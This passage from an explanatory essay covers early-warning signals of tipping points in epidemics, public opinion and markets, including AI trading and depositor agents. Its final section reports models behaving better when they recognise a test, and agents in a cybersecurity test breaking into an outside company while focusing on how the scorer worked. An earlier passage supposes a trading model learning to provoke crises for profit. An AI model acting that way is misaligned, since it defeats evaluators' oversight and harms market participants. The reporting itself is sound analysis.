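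The reaction also removes critical slowing down. Without the reaction, an epidemic in which each case causes one new case has a recovery rate of zero. On the plateau, if people respond to deaths without delay and cases become infectious at once, the recovery rate is γk(1 − 1/R₀). This is 0.2 a day in the example, so a deviation halves in three and a half days. An analyst looking for slow recovery would find none, even though infections would at first double about every three days if people stopped reacting.

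### Waves

People hear about a death weeks after the infection that caused it. When Weitz and colleagues added a hospital stay averaging 7 to 28 days before each death, their simulated epidemics came in waves, and longer stays produced larger waves. The next table shows what their equations imply for small deviations from the plateau, with R₀ = 2.5, k = 2 and a latent period (the time before an infected person becomes infectious) of two days.

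| Average hospital stay before death (days) | Recovery rate per day | Days between waves | Size of each wave relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | No waves | – |
| 7 | 0.053 | 48 | 8% |
| 14 | 0.027 | 64 | 18% |
| 28 | 0.014 | 88 | 30% |

A hospital stay of 28 days cuts the recovery rate to about a sixteenth. Variance and autocorrelation would rise as they do before a tipping point, even though neither the virus nor people's caution had changed. These waves die out because hospital stays vary in length, which spreads people's reaction over time. If every death affected behaviour after exactly the same delay, and there were no latent period, the waves would persist once the delay exceeded about eight days. Health agencies could shorten the delay by publicising infections or hospital admissions, which rise before deaths do. A forecast of deaths could also shorten it, if the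 forecast accounted for how people would react to it.

According to *Robustness of behaviourally-induced oscillations in epidemic models* (2020), oscillations are generally likely when people respond to the level of infection in the whole population. The model in *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (July 2026) adds fatigue, which makes people's awareness of the risk wear off. In this model, awareness reduces the long-run infectious share from 5.8 to 1.6 percent, but waves come further apart and take longer to die out. The model also produces waves without awareness, so awareness prolongs them but is not their original cause. An analyst who compared populations with and without awareness by how quickly their waves die out would think the aware population was more fragile, even though it has less disease.

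Weitz and colleagues checked their explanation against 2020 data on deaths and mobile phone locations from 17 US states. If people responded only to deaths, they should have stayed cautious at least until deaths peaked. In most of the states, they started moving around more before the peak. New York and Washington were the exceptions. The team could reproduce the usual pattern by adding fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks to the model, but they offered this version only as a proof of concept, and a model with more adjustable parts fits data more easily. The data show that the public's feedback gain can fall while deaths are still rising, so a formula with a constant δc will not predict real plateaus well.

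### Fear and lockdown orders

The model assumes that people react to information, but in spring 2020 many were also under orders to stay at home. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, working paper 2020, journal version 2021) uses phone records of visits to 2.25 million US businesses to separate the two influences. It compares businesses in the same commuting zone, the area within which people travel to work, but on opposite sides of a state or county border. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under a stay-at-home order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa were not.

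Visits fell by about 60 percent, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. A simple comparison of counties and weeks with and without orders would have suggested that the orders roughly halved visits. Most of this apparent effect disappeared when the two researchers compared neighbours in the same week, because the spreading virus had both frightened customers and prompted the orders. Customers stayed away more where more people had died locally, and at face value the rise in local deaths accounts for about half of the total decline. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5 percent.

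A follow-up summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute again found that policy had a modest effect, 8.9 percent compared with 7.7 percent in the spring. Recent deaths influenced customers most in the summer, while the cumulative toll mattered more later. Weitz and colleagues had treated awareness of recent deaths and awareness of the cumulative toll as separate. In their model, people who respond to the cumulative toll bring deaths down quickly after a peak, because the toll never falls.

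Other researchers gave policy a larger role. Goolsbee and Syverson cite work by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60 percent of the fall in US employment to state policies. That work could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) also cautions that its estimate of fear cannot be read as causal, because it lacks data from places without restrictions.

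A more specific difficulty is that a lockdown order also acts as a warning. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* pointed out in 2025 that households may take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is severe. Residents of Davenport could read about the order across the river and stay at home because of it, and a comparison across the border would count their reaction as voluntary. The figure of 7 points therefore measures the legal force of the orders and leaves out some of what people learned from them. This weakens the claim that lockdowns mattered little and strengthens the evidence that people respond to public information.

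### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

If a warning persuades people to prevent an epidemic, the forecast will look wrong. Suppose a health agency issues ten warnings, eight of which would have come true if nobody had acted, and public action prevents six of those eight epidemics. Only two epidemics then follow the ten warnings. An agency that issued warnings at random, and that everybody ignored, would have the same record if a fifth of outbreaks grew into epidemics anyway. King and Mertens worried about warnings that make themselves come true, but here a good warning prevents the epidemic that would have confirmed it.

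On 26 September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. CDC's *Questions and Answers* gives the paper's main forecast as about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Both figures assumed no additional interventions and no change in community behavior.

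The epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases and 11,308 deaths, according to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*. The forecast of 550,000 is the fair comparison because it also counted only reported cases, and it was about 19 times too high. But its condition did not hold. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) on its revised estimates pointed to new treatment units, home care kits and public education. *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's role, credits the forecast with helping to set off the international response. In the model, each month's delay also roughly tripled the number of cases at the peak.

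CDC had a stake in that conclusion, and the figures for individual countries make it harder to attribute the whole gap between forecast and reported cases to the response. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the forecast with the cases reported by 27 December 2014.

| Country | Forecast without further action | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 226,000 | 8,012 |
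| Sierra Leone | 7,600 | 9,409 |

The forecast was 28 times too high for Liberia but too low for Sierra Leone, where people were also trying to stop the disease. Forecasts that did assume people would act were also too high. *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity* cites a model that predicted 40,000 cases in Montserrado, one Liberian county, even with much stronger control measures. That is five times what the whole country had reported by late December. The paper considers another explanation, that some people were much more exposed to the virus than others. An epidemic slows early if it infects the most exposed people first, whether or not anyone heeds a warning.

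Changes in behaviour still explain part of the gap. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* extrapolated from cases in June and July 2014, allowing for treatment beds added later but not for any change in behaviour. Half of the simulations produced at least 13,411 cases in the county by 1 November. The model fitted the reported cases well once it included gradually rising awareness. That awareness began to rise too early for CDC's forecast, published in late September, to have had much influence on it, so people in Lofa were probably reacting mainly to deaths around them.

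Forecasters can make such warnings easier to judge by stating what they assume about behaviour. Once the epidemic is over, they can rerun the model with the actual numbers of contacts, hospital beds and safe burials. The original warning was probably sound if the new result is close to the real case count, but the model was wrong if it still predicts far too many cases. *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, a forecast from October 2014, came nearer to this approach by letting rates of hospital admission and safe burial change over time. Comparing districts that acted at different dates would also help, because those that acted late give some indication of what would have happened elsewhere.

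### Google Flu Trends

Public attention can also distort an indicator without changing the epidemic. In 2008 Google began estimating flu activity from people's searches. According to the review *Social media*, the company tested 50 million common searches against CDC's records of flu-like illness and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates, called Google Flu Trends, appeared one to two weeks before the official figures.

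People search for flu when they are ill, but also when they read about it. Suppose that half of the people with flu search for it and that 0.2 percent of everyone else does. If 1 percent of the population has flu, about 0.7 percent searches. Then the news covers a bad flu season, and the share of healthy people who search triples to 0.6 percent. Searches rise to 1.1 percent of the population, and a formula fitted before the coverage would give an estimate of 1.8 percent of people with flu.

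Google's flu estimates missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic in the United States, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. In the winter of 2012–13 they were much too high and put the peak three weeks late. Google recalibrated the formula after each failure and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. *Social media* lists news coverage and searches about illnesses with similar symptoms as explanations for the overestimates. Chance may also have contributed, since Google chose the 45 searches that best matched past flu seasons from 50 million, and some of them will have matched by luck.

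The problem was visible in earlier data. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* compared Google Flu Trends estimates with the share of laboratory tests that found flu, over five seasons from 2003. The correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for CDC's reports of flu-like illness. Many of the poorly fitting estimates came from the 2003–04 season, when many children died and flu was prominent in the news. Warnings also matter most in heavily reported seasons like this one. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* found that searches for flu jumped along with interest in COVID-19 at the start of the pandemic, with no matching jump in recorded flu-like illness.

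None of these people wanted to move the indicator, unlike the traders who asked for a higher or lower LIBOR. But if journalists reported a high estimate and their readers then searched for flu, those searches would raise the next estimate. The published evidence does not show how strong this feedback loop was.

### Warning signs in attitudes to vaccines

Searches and posts may be more useful as evidence of opinion than of illness. Pananos, Bury and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior*, looked for critical slowing down in attitudes to the measles vaccine before an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014. Their model combines the spread of measles with the spread of opinions. Let x be the share of people who favour vaccination, κ the speed at which people adopt one another's views, n the strength of social norms, and w the perceived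 risk of the vaccine relative to that of the disease:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(n(2x − 1) + I − w)

Social norms favour whichever view is more common, which makes vaccination a strategic complement. If almost everyone favours the vaccine and nobody is infected, a small group of opponents shrinks at the rate κ(n − w). As w rises from 50 to 90 percent of n, this rate falls to a fifth of its initial value. It reaches zero at w = n, and beyond that point support collapses and measles returns. But an outbreak pushes opinion back towards vaccination. It raises the rate to κ(n − w + I), where I is the level of infection, and may also reduce w by reminding people how dangerous measles is. Pananos and colleagues call this faster recovery of opinion "critical speeding up".

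One study classified Twitter posts from 2011 to 2016 as for or against the measles vaccine, usually called MMR, and also analysed Google searches for "measles" and "MMR". Among Californian posts in favour of the vaccine, the variance, the lag-1 autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) all rose before the measles outbreak and fell afterwards. Vaccination of children entering kindergarten in California had been falling before the outbreak, and it began to recover before the state tightened its rules.

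The results were less consistent elsewhere. Variance rose in both national sets of pro-vaccine posts, but autocorrelation rose in only one. Among anti-vaccine posts, autocorrelation rose in one of three sets, and the coefficient of variation fell for most of the period before the outbreak. The indicators are also unreliable in single runs of Pananos and colleagues' own model, where each rose and then fell in only about two-thirds of the simulations.

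Growing interest in measles could have produced some of these signs. The variance of a random count normally rises with its average, and subtracting the trend from the number of posts does not remove this effect. Pananos and colleagues argue that growth in the number of Twitter users could not explain why the indicators fell after the outbreak. But a rise and fall in interest in measles could explain it. The rise in the coefficient of variation in California is stronger evidence, because more posts alone would normally reduce it. With only one outbreak to study, the team did not claim to have established the cause.

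Olajide, Lutscher and Smith? (2026), in *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment*, reported less encouraging results. They simulated a disease as it crossed the threshold to test which data would give a warning. Reported infections worked best, while the variance and autocorrelation of social media posts had little predictive power. However, posts in their model reflect the disease but do not affect behaviour, so the simulations did not test whether posts can reveal a coming shift in opinion.

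Recent models represent opinion in more detail. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) models a population in which some people's beliefs about vaccines can stay fixed while others' change along with the epidemic. This matters for forecasts because people who ignore case counts weaken the feedback that would otherwise pull a population back from the threshold, so two communities with the same vaccination rate could respond very differently to the same small outbreak.

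If a health agency published an indicator based on posts, campaigners on either side could also move it by posting more. Kindergarten vaccination records are much harder to distort, but California's appear only once a year. The agency could use the posts as an early sign and check them against the records before announcing that support for vaccination was about to collapse.

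## AI agents that can read the indicator

An AI agent that trades shares or manages deposits can calculate a variance as easily as an analyst can, and it can learn by trial and error which actions are profitable when the variance rises. Its reactions may erase the signs of critical slowing down, amplify them, or produce false ones in a system that is no closer to tipping. The equation for a controlled machine shows when each effect occurs. The effect AI agents would have in practice is much less certain, because nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

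### Erasing, amplifying and imitating the signs

Suppose that a market price behaves like a machine with feedback gain K:

dx = −(λ + K)x dt + σ dW

Here x is the price's deviation from its normal level, and K is the combined gain of all the agents. Engineers choose K for a machine, but when agents learn from their profits, K can end up positive or negative. It becomes positive if they learn to trade against deviations, which is profitable when a deviation is likely to shrink. It becomes negative if they learn to sell into a falling market, which is profitable when others are about to sell too.

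Agents that trade against deviations raise the effective recovery rate and hide the warning sign, as a drone's controller does. Unlike the controller, they may all reach their loss limits at once and stop trading. K, the strength of their correction, then drops to zero. If λ, the recovery rate without them, has meanwhile fallen below zero, the next deviation grows.

Agents who follow one another have the opposite effect. With λ = 1 and K = −0.5, the recovery rate halves and the variance doubles from 0.5 to 1. The tipping point also moves closer, because recovery now stops when λ falls to 0.5 instead of zero. If λ falls from 1 to 0.6, the variance rises from 1 to 5, whereas without the agents it would rise only from 0.5 to 0.83. This larger rise correctly shows that the market as a whole is fragile, but an analyst who overlooked the agents would conclude that λ had fallen to 0.1.

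The signs can also appear when neither λ nor K has changed. Suppose all the agents read the same alarm, such as a popular risk score, and it changes for reasons unrelated to x. They buy or sell together, and their combined push has a variance of v and fades at the rate κ. This adds v/(λ(λ + κ)) to the variance of x. With λ = 1, κ = 0.1 and v = 4.95, the variance rises from 0.5 to 5 and the lag-1 autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. A market whose λ had fallen to 0.1 would show the same two values. If the shocks and the push are normally distributed, the two markets match at every time lag, so no statistical test on the price record alone could tell them apart.

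| Agents' behaviour (λ = 1, σ = 1) | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Fall in λ that would stop recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Lean against deviations (K = 2) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Follow deviations (K = −0.5) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| React together to an unrelated alarm | 5.00 | 0.90 | 1 |

Agents can imitate a warning sign only if they act alike. If 100 agents with pushes of the same size each followed a separate, unrelated alarm, most of their trades would cancel out and the variance would be only 0.55. An outside disturbance of known size would expose an imitated sign, because the disturbance would still fade quickly. Supervisors can rarely disturb a market on purpose, but they can collect the agents' orders and subtract their effect.

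K also changes as the agents learn and as their owners retrain them on prices that the agents' trades have moved. Fybish and Susnjak note that such feedback may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Trading algorithms that watch the last price

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that algorithms change their behaviour because they can read an indicator. It simulates a market in which two algorithms receive an asset's true value and trade with less informed investors. The algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of learning from rewards. Each keeps a table that scores every order size in every situation. After a trade, it moves the relevant score 1 percent of the way towards the profit from that trade plus the discounted value of the next situation. It tries orders at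 random at first, and later nearly always picks the highest-scoring one.

Each algorithm receives the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. The algorithms cannot communicate, and their designers did not program them to cooperate. Dou and colleagues measured cooperation on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for two traders who act as a single monopolist. In a market with little random trading, cooperation averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulated sessions, and profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level.

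The algorithms earned more by trading less on what they knew, which also made the price respond less to that information. The model's equations imply that if the asset's value falls by 30 in this market, the price falls by 20 under full competition and by 15 under a monopoly. At a cooperation score of 0.75, the price falls by about 17.5, so an analyst watching it would see a drop about an eighth smaller than under full competition.

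The algorithms avoided competing by reacting to the previous price. If the price had moved unusually far for the change in the asset's value, both traded aggressively in the next period, which hurt them both. To test this, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected outside order. An order equal to 0.25 percent of an algorithm's usual trade had no effect on average, but orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent all set off bursts of aggressive trading of similar size, which faded after about two periods. The algorithms had in effect learned a threshold for trading aggressively, and a random order could make both of them do so even though nothing about the asset had changed. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price, cooperation fell to zero.

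In a market with a lot of random trading, profits were also above the competitive level, but for a different reason. A large order sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. The algorithm then gives it a low score and stops trying it, so the score is never corrected. Large orders that were lucky get a high score, but the algorithm repeats them until the score comes down. The algorithms again trade cautiously and make the price less informative, but they do so without reacting to the previous price.

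Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", asking, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" The objection is fair in a legal case, but the behaviour makes the price less informative whatever it is called.

The training is a bigger problem. The algorithms took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, day and night, that would take from about eight months to 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train algorithms in simulated markets before using them. But the two algorithms learned to cooperate by trading against each other, and rival firms' algorithms would normally train separately. Cooperation also weakened with more than a few informed traders.

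### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether language models follow other traders. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and participants trade it one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70 percent of the time.

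Suppose the first participant buys. This suggests a good signal, so the price rises to about 70. If the next participant has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out, and the asset is worth 50 on average. Selling at 70 is then the right choice, and a participant who buys despite the bad signal is following the crowd.

According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the language models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Cascades, in which participants ignore their own signals and copy others, made up 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of the professionals'. In the equation, replacing these professionals with language models would make K less negative.

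That result is reassuring about imitation of other traders, but the experiment gave each model an independent signal. In a real market, models trained on the same text may interpret news in the same way, so they could all sell at once without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee also found that the models would herd when herding was profitable and they were instructed to maximise profit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that whether herding is rational makes no difference to extreme losses, and notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress.

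Other market experiments disagree about bubbles. Thomas Henning and colleagues put language models into a trading game in which human players often produce a bubble and a crash. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), they report that the models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value. The models' strategies also varied less than people's. This helps keep prices stable while the models value the asset correctly, but leaves fewer traders to take the other side when they are wrong. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a later study of language models in asset markets, concludes that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form, and that models trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile.

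### Simulated depositors

A bank run gives agents a stronger reason to follow one another than a share price does, because those who withdraw late may get nothing. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulates a bank with 15 depositors, all played by the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor sees its own position and the bank's financial condition from the previous round, then states a probability of withdrawing, which the software uses to draw its decision at random. The bank pays from its cash first and then by selling assets at a discount, so every withdrawal weakens it.

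The AI agents acting as depositors were not told to cause trouble, and the bank would survive if they kept their money in it. Yet it failed in 27 of 35 runs, or 77 percent. The agents' average stated probability of withdrawing rose towards 53 percent. The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models tested and survived all five runs with one. That model then failed all five runs of a similar game about lenders renewing a loan, so its success in one kind of crisis did not carry over to the other.

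Fu and colleagues also let the depositors make binding promises to stay.

| Arrangement | Banks that survived, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| No promises | 8 |
| The bank pays depositors who promise to stay | 19 |
| The bank asks for unpaid promises | 25 |
| Depositors form their own coalition | 26 |

Paying for promises worked less well than asking for them, partly because the payments added to what the bank owed. Promises also had to come early. In the bank runs, depositors who had not joined a coalition put their chance of withdrawing at only about 20 percent. One put it at 5 percent, citing the certified total of promises and the absence of withdrawals. Publishing a reassuring number can therefore calm AI depositors, much as the government's guarantee calmed Northern Rock's savers.

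The 77 percent failure rate is weak evidence about real banks because Fu and colleagues chose a bank on the edge between survival and failure, although only 3 of 20 banks survived when they made conditions more favourable. With five trials per model, the estimated differences between models are also rough. The experiment had no group of depositors who could not see the bank's condition, so it cannot show whether seeing it caused the bank runs. Depositors without that information might have stayed calm or withdrawn their money sooner.

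### Speed, similarity and profit from stress

Officials worry more about many agents acting alike than about one badly designed agent. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune (2025) that many AI models learn from the same data. If only a few companies supplied the models, he said, large numbers of investors might buy or sell at the same time. In the equation, this corresponds to the shared alarm that looks like a loss of stability, or to a negative K if selling causes more selling.

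Jón Daníelsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI systems can work out whether other institutions are likely to withdraw their money, and act on it, much faster than people can, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. Systems trained on similar data are also more likely to make the same decision. Daníelsson and Uthemann therefore want the authorities to have their own AI systems and emergency lending that starts automatically.

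The same reasoning also allows for a better outcome, because a panic may never start if AI systems quickly conclude that the others will stay. Daníelsson and Uthemann accept that AI may steady markets in normal times. Fast buyers can also step in when fast sellers push a price too low. Investors with similar data may still trade differently, because a pension fund and a hedge fund have different goals and limits. US stock exchanges already stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent before mid-afternoon, which gives people time to intervene. Bank deposits have no such pause, so the argument about speed is stronger for bank runs than for share sales.

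Speed alone does not remove the statistical signs. If everything in a market happens 100 times faster, an analyst who collects data 100 times as often will calculate the same autocorrelation. But a warning that used to come ten days ahead would come only 2.4 hours ahead, which is too late for a committee that meets once a week.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the further possibility in *Financial Stability in Focus* that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in times of stress, and then act to make stress more likely. Such a model would resemble the traders who pushed LIBOR and VIX for profit, except that nobody would have told it to do so. It would have an incentive to increase both the warning indicator and the actual danger.

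No published case shows a model learning to cause a crisis. The closest evidence, from Dou and colleagues, shows algorithms learning to trade more gently. Learning to cause a crisis would be harder because a model would need to profit from several crises, and crises are rare. In the Q-learning simulations, large random losses also drove the algorithms away from bold trades. However, a firm that trains its model in a simulator can put it through thousands of crises, so the lack of real examples is only slightly reassuring.

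### A model of AI and systemic risk

In their preprint *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) claim to measure how much AI already adds to market losses. They multiply AI's share of the market, φ, by the similarity of AI signals, ρ, and the strength with which prices affect the real value of firms, β. They then divide by the price impact (how far a given order moves the price) to get r. Extreme losses grow by the factor 1/(1 − r), which has the same form as the stable forecast. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 percent larger.

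These figures depend on weak measurements. No public data show which investors use AI, so Meng and Chen infer a share of 0.70 from a trend towards more similar portfolios. But they also want to use AI to explain why portfolios are similar. They estimate β at 0.28 from how long prices stay away from analysts' estimates of value, and concede that slow, rational learning could produce the same pattern. The product of the three estimates is about 0.12, so the two ends of the range for r require price impacts of 0.78 and 0.34.

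The portfolio data are real and cover 99.5 million holdings that US investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. This small change could be due to the growth of index funds and of a few very large technology companies. To isolate the effect of AI, Meng and Chen use a variable that combines how much each manager held of the 50 most popular shares with the similarity of all the other managers' portfolios. This variable may reflect a preference for popular shares as well as readiness to use AI. Meng and Chen ran several checks, including one on managers with no index holdings, and call the result suggestive.

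The paper's evidence on crashes within a single day is weaker still, because the model generated it. For example, its figure for Japan's crash of August 2024, a fall of 8.5 percent in 15 minutes, is simulated.

Meng and Chen expect a market dominated by similar AI systems to be calmer than usual on most days and worse in a crash. This prediction matters for warning indicators even if the estimates are poor, because variance would fall as the danger grew, as it can when firms follow value-at-risk limits. But their simulation fits the prediction badly, since volatility is up to 48 percent above the baseline when AI use and similarity are high.

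### How far markets excite themselves

Researchers have data on a related question, whether automated trading has made markets react more to their own price changes. In 2012 Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette fitted a Hawkes process, a model also used for earthquakes and their aftershocks, to price changes in S&P 500 futures. In this model, each price change can trigger others, and the branching ratio n is the average number it triggers directly. A single piece of outside news therefore leads to an average of 1/(1 − n) price changes in total.

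Filimonov and Sornette found that n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007 onwards. At those values, one piece of news would have led to about 1.4 price changes in 1998 and at least 3.3 from 2007 onwards. K therefore seems to have become more negative as computers took over trading.

Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2013). They studied the same futures from 1998 to 2011 and found that n stayed close to 1 while reactions sped up. In their view, the earlier estimates missed reactions that take hours or days. Suppose each change triggers an average of 0.99 others throughout the period, but the number triggered within minutes rises from 0.3 in 1998 to 0.7 ten years later. An analyst who looks only at the first few minutes would see n more than double, although traders had only become faster.

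Filimonov and Sornette replied that errors in the data and changes in the flow of news can make n look close to 1 when it is not. This could happen, for example, with a method that Hardiman and Bouchaud proposed in 2014. It estimates n by counting price changes in long periods of equal length and setting the variance of the counts, divided by their mean, equal to 1/(1 − n)². If no price change triggered another, but news produced an average of 50 changes in quiet periods and 150 in busy ones, the counts could have a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,600. The formula would then give n = 0.80, although the true value is zero.

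Both criticisms are sound, but they would change the estimate in opposite directions, so the true level of n remains uncertain. The claim that automation raised n is weaker than it first appeared, because faster reactions alone could produce the same rise. If n has always been close to 1, an analyst could not use a high value as a warning. None of these data cover the language models now entering finance.

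### The missing experiment

AI agents also notice indicators outside markets. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that models sometimes behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. In August 2026 METR, which also evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI agents that broke into an outside company during a cybersecurity test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. Neither finding concerns a tipping point, but an agent that can recognise a measurement may learn to change the result.

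No published study appears to have measured critical slowing down among AI agents that can see the indicator. The experiments with trading algorithms and depositors measure profits, prices and failures, but not whether variance and autocorrelation rise before a collapse. Twelve rounds of a bank run would be too few to show this, because an autocorrelation estimated from 12 independent readings is typically off by almost 0.3. The claims that learning agents erase, amplify or imitate these signs therefore rest on equations and on simulations built to answer other questions.

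The bank-run simulation could be adapted to test whether agents that read a warning indicator produce the warning sign themselves or hide it. Researchers would run it for several hundred rounds while slowly lowering the value of the bank's assets. One group of agents would see no indicator, another would see the true variance of withdrawals, and a third would see readings copied from an unrelated run. Occasionally, the researchers would withdraw a fixed sum and measure how quickly deposits recovered. If the variance rose in the third group while deposits recovered as fast as in the first, the agents would have produced the sign themselves. If the variance stayed low in the second group until the bank failed, the agents would have hidden the sign.
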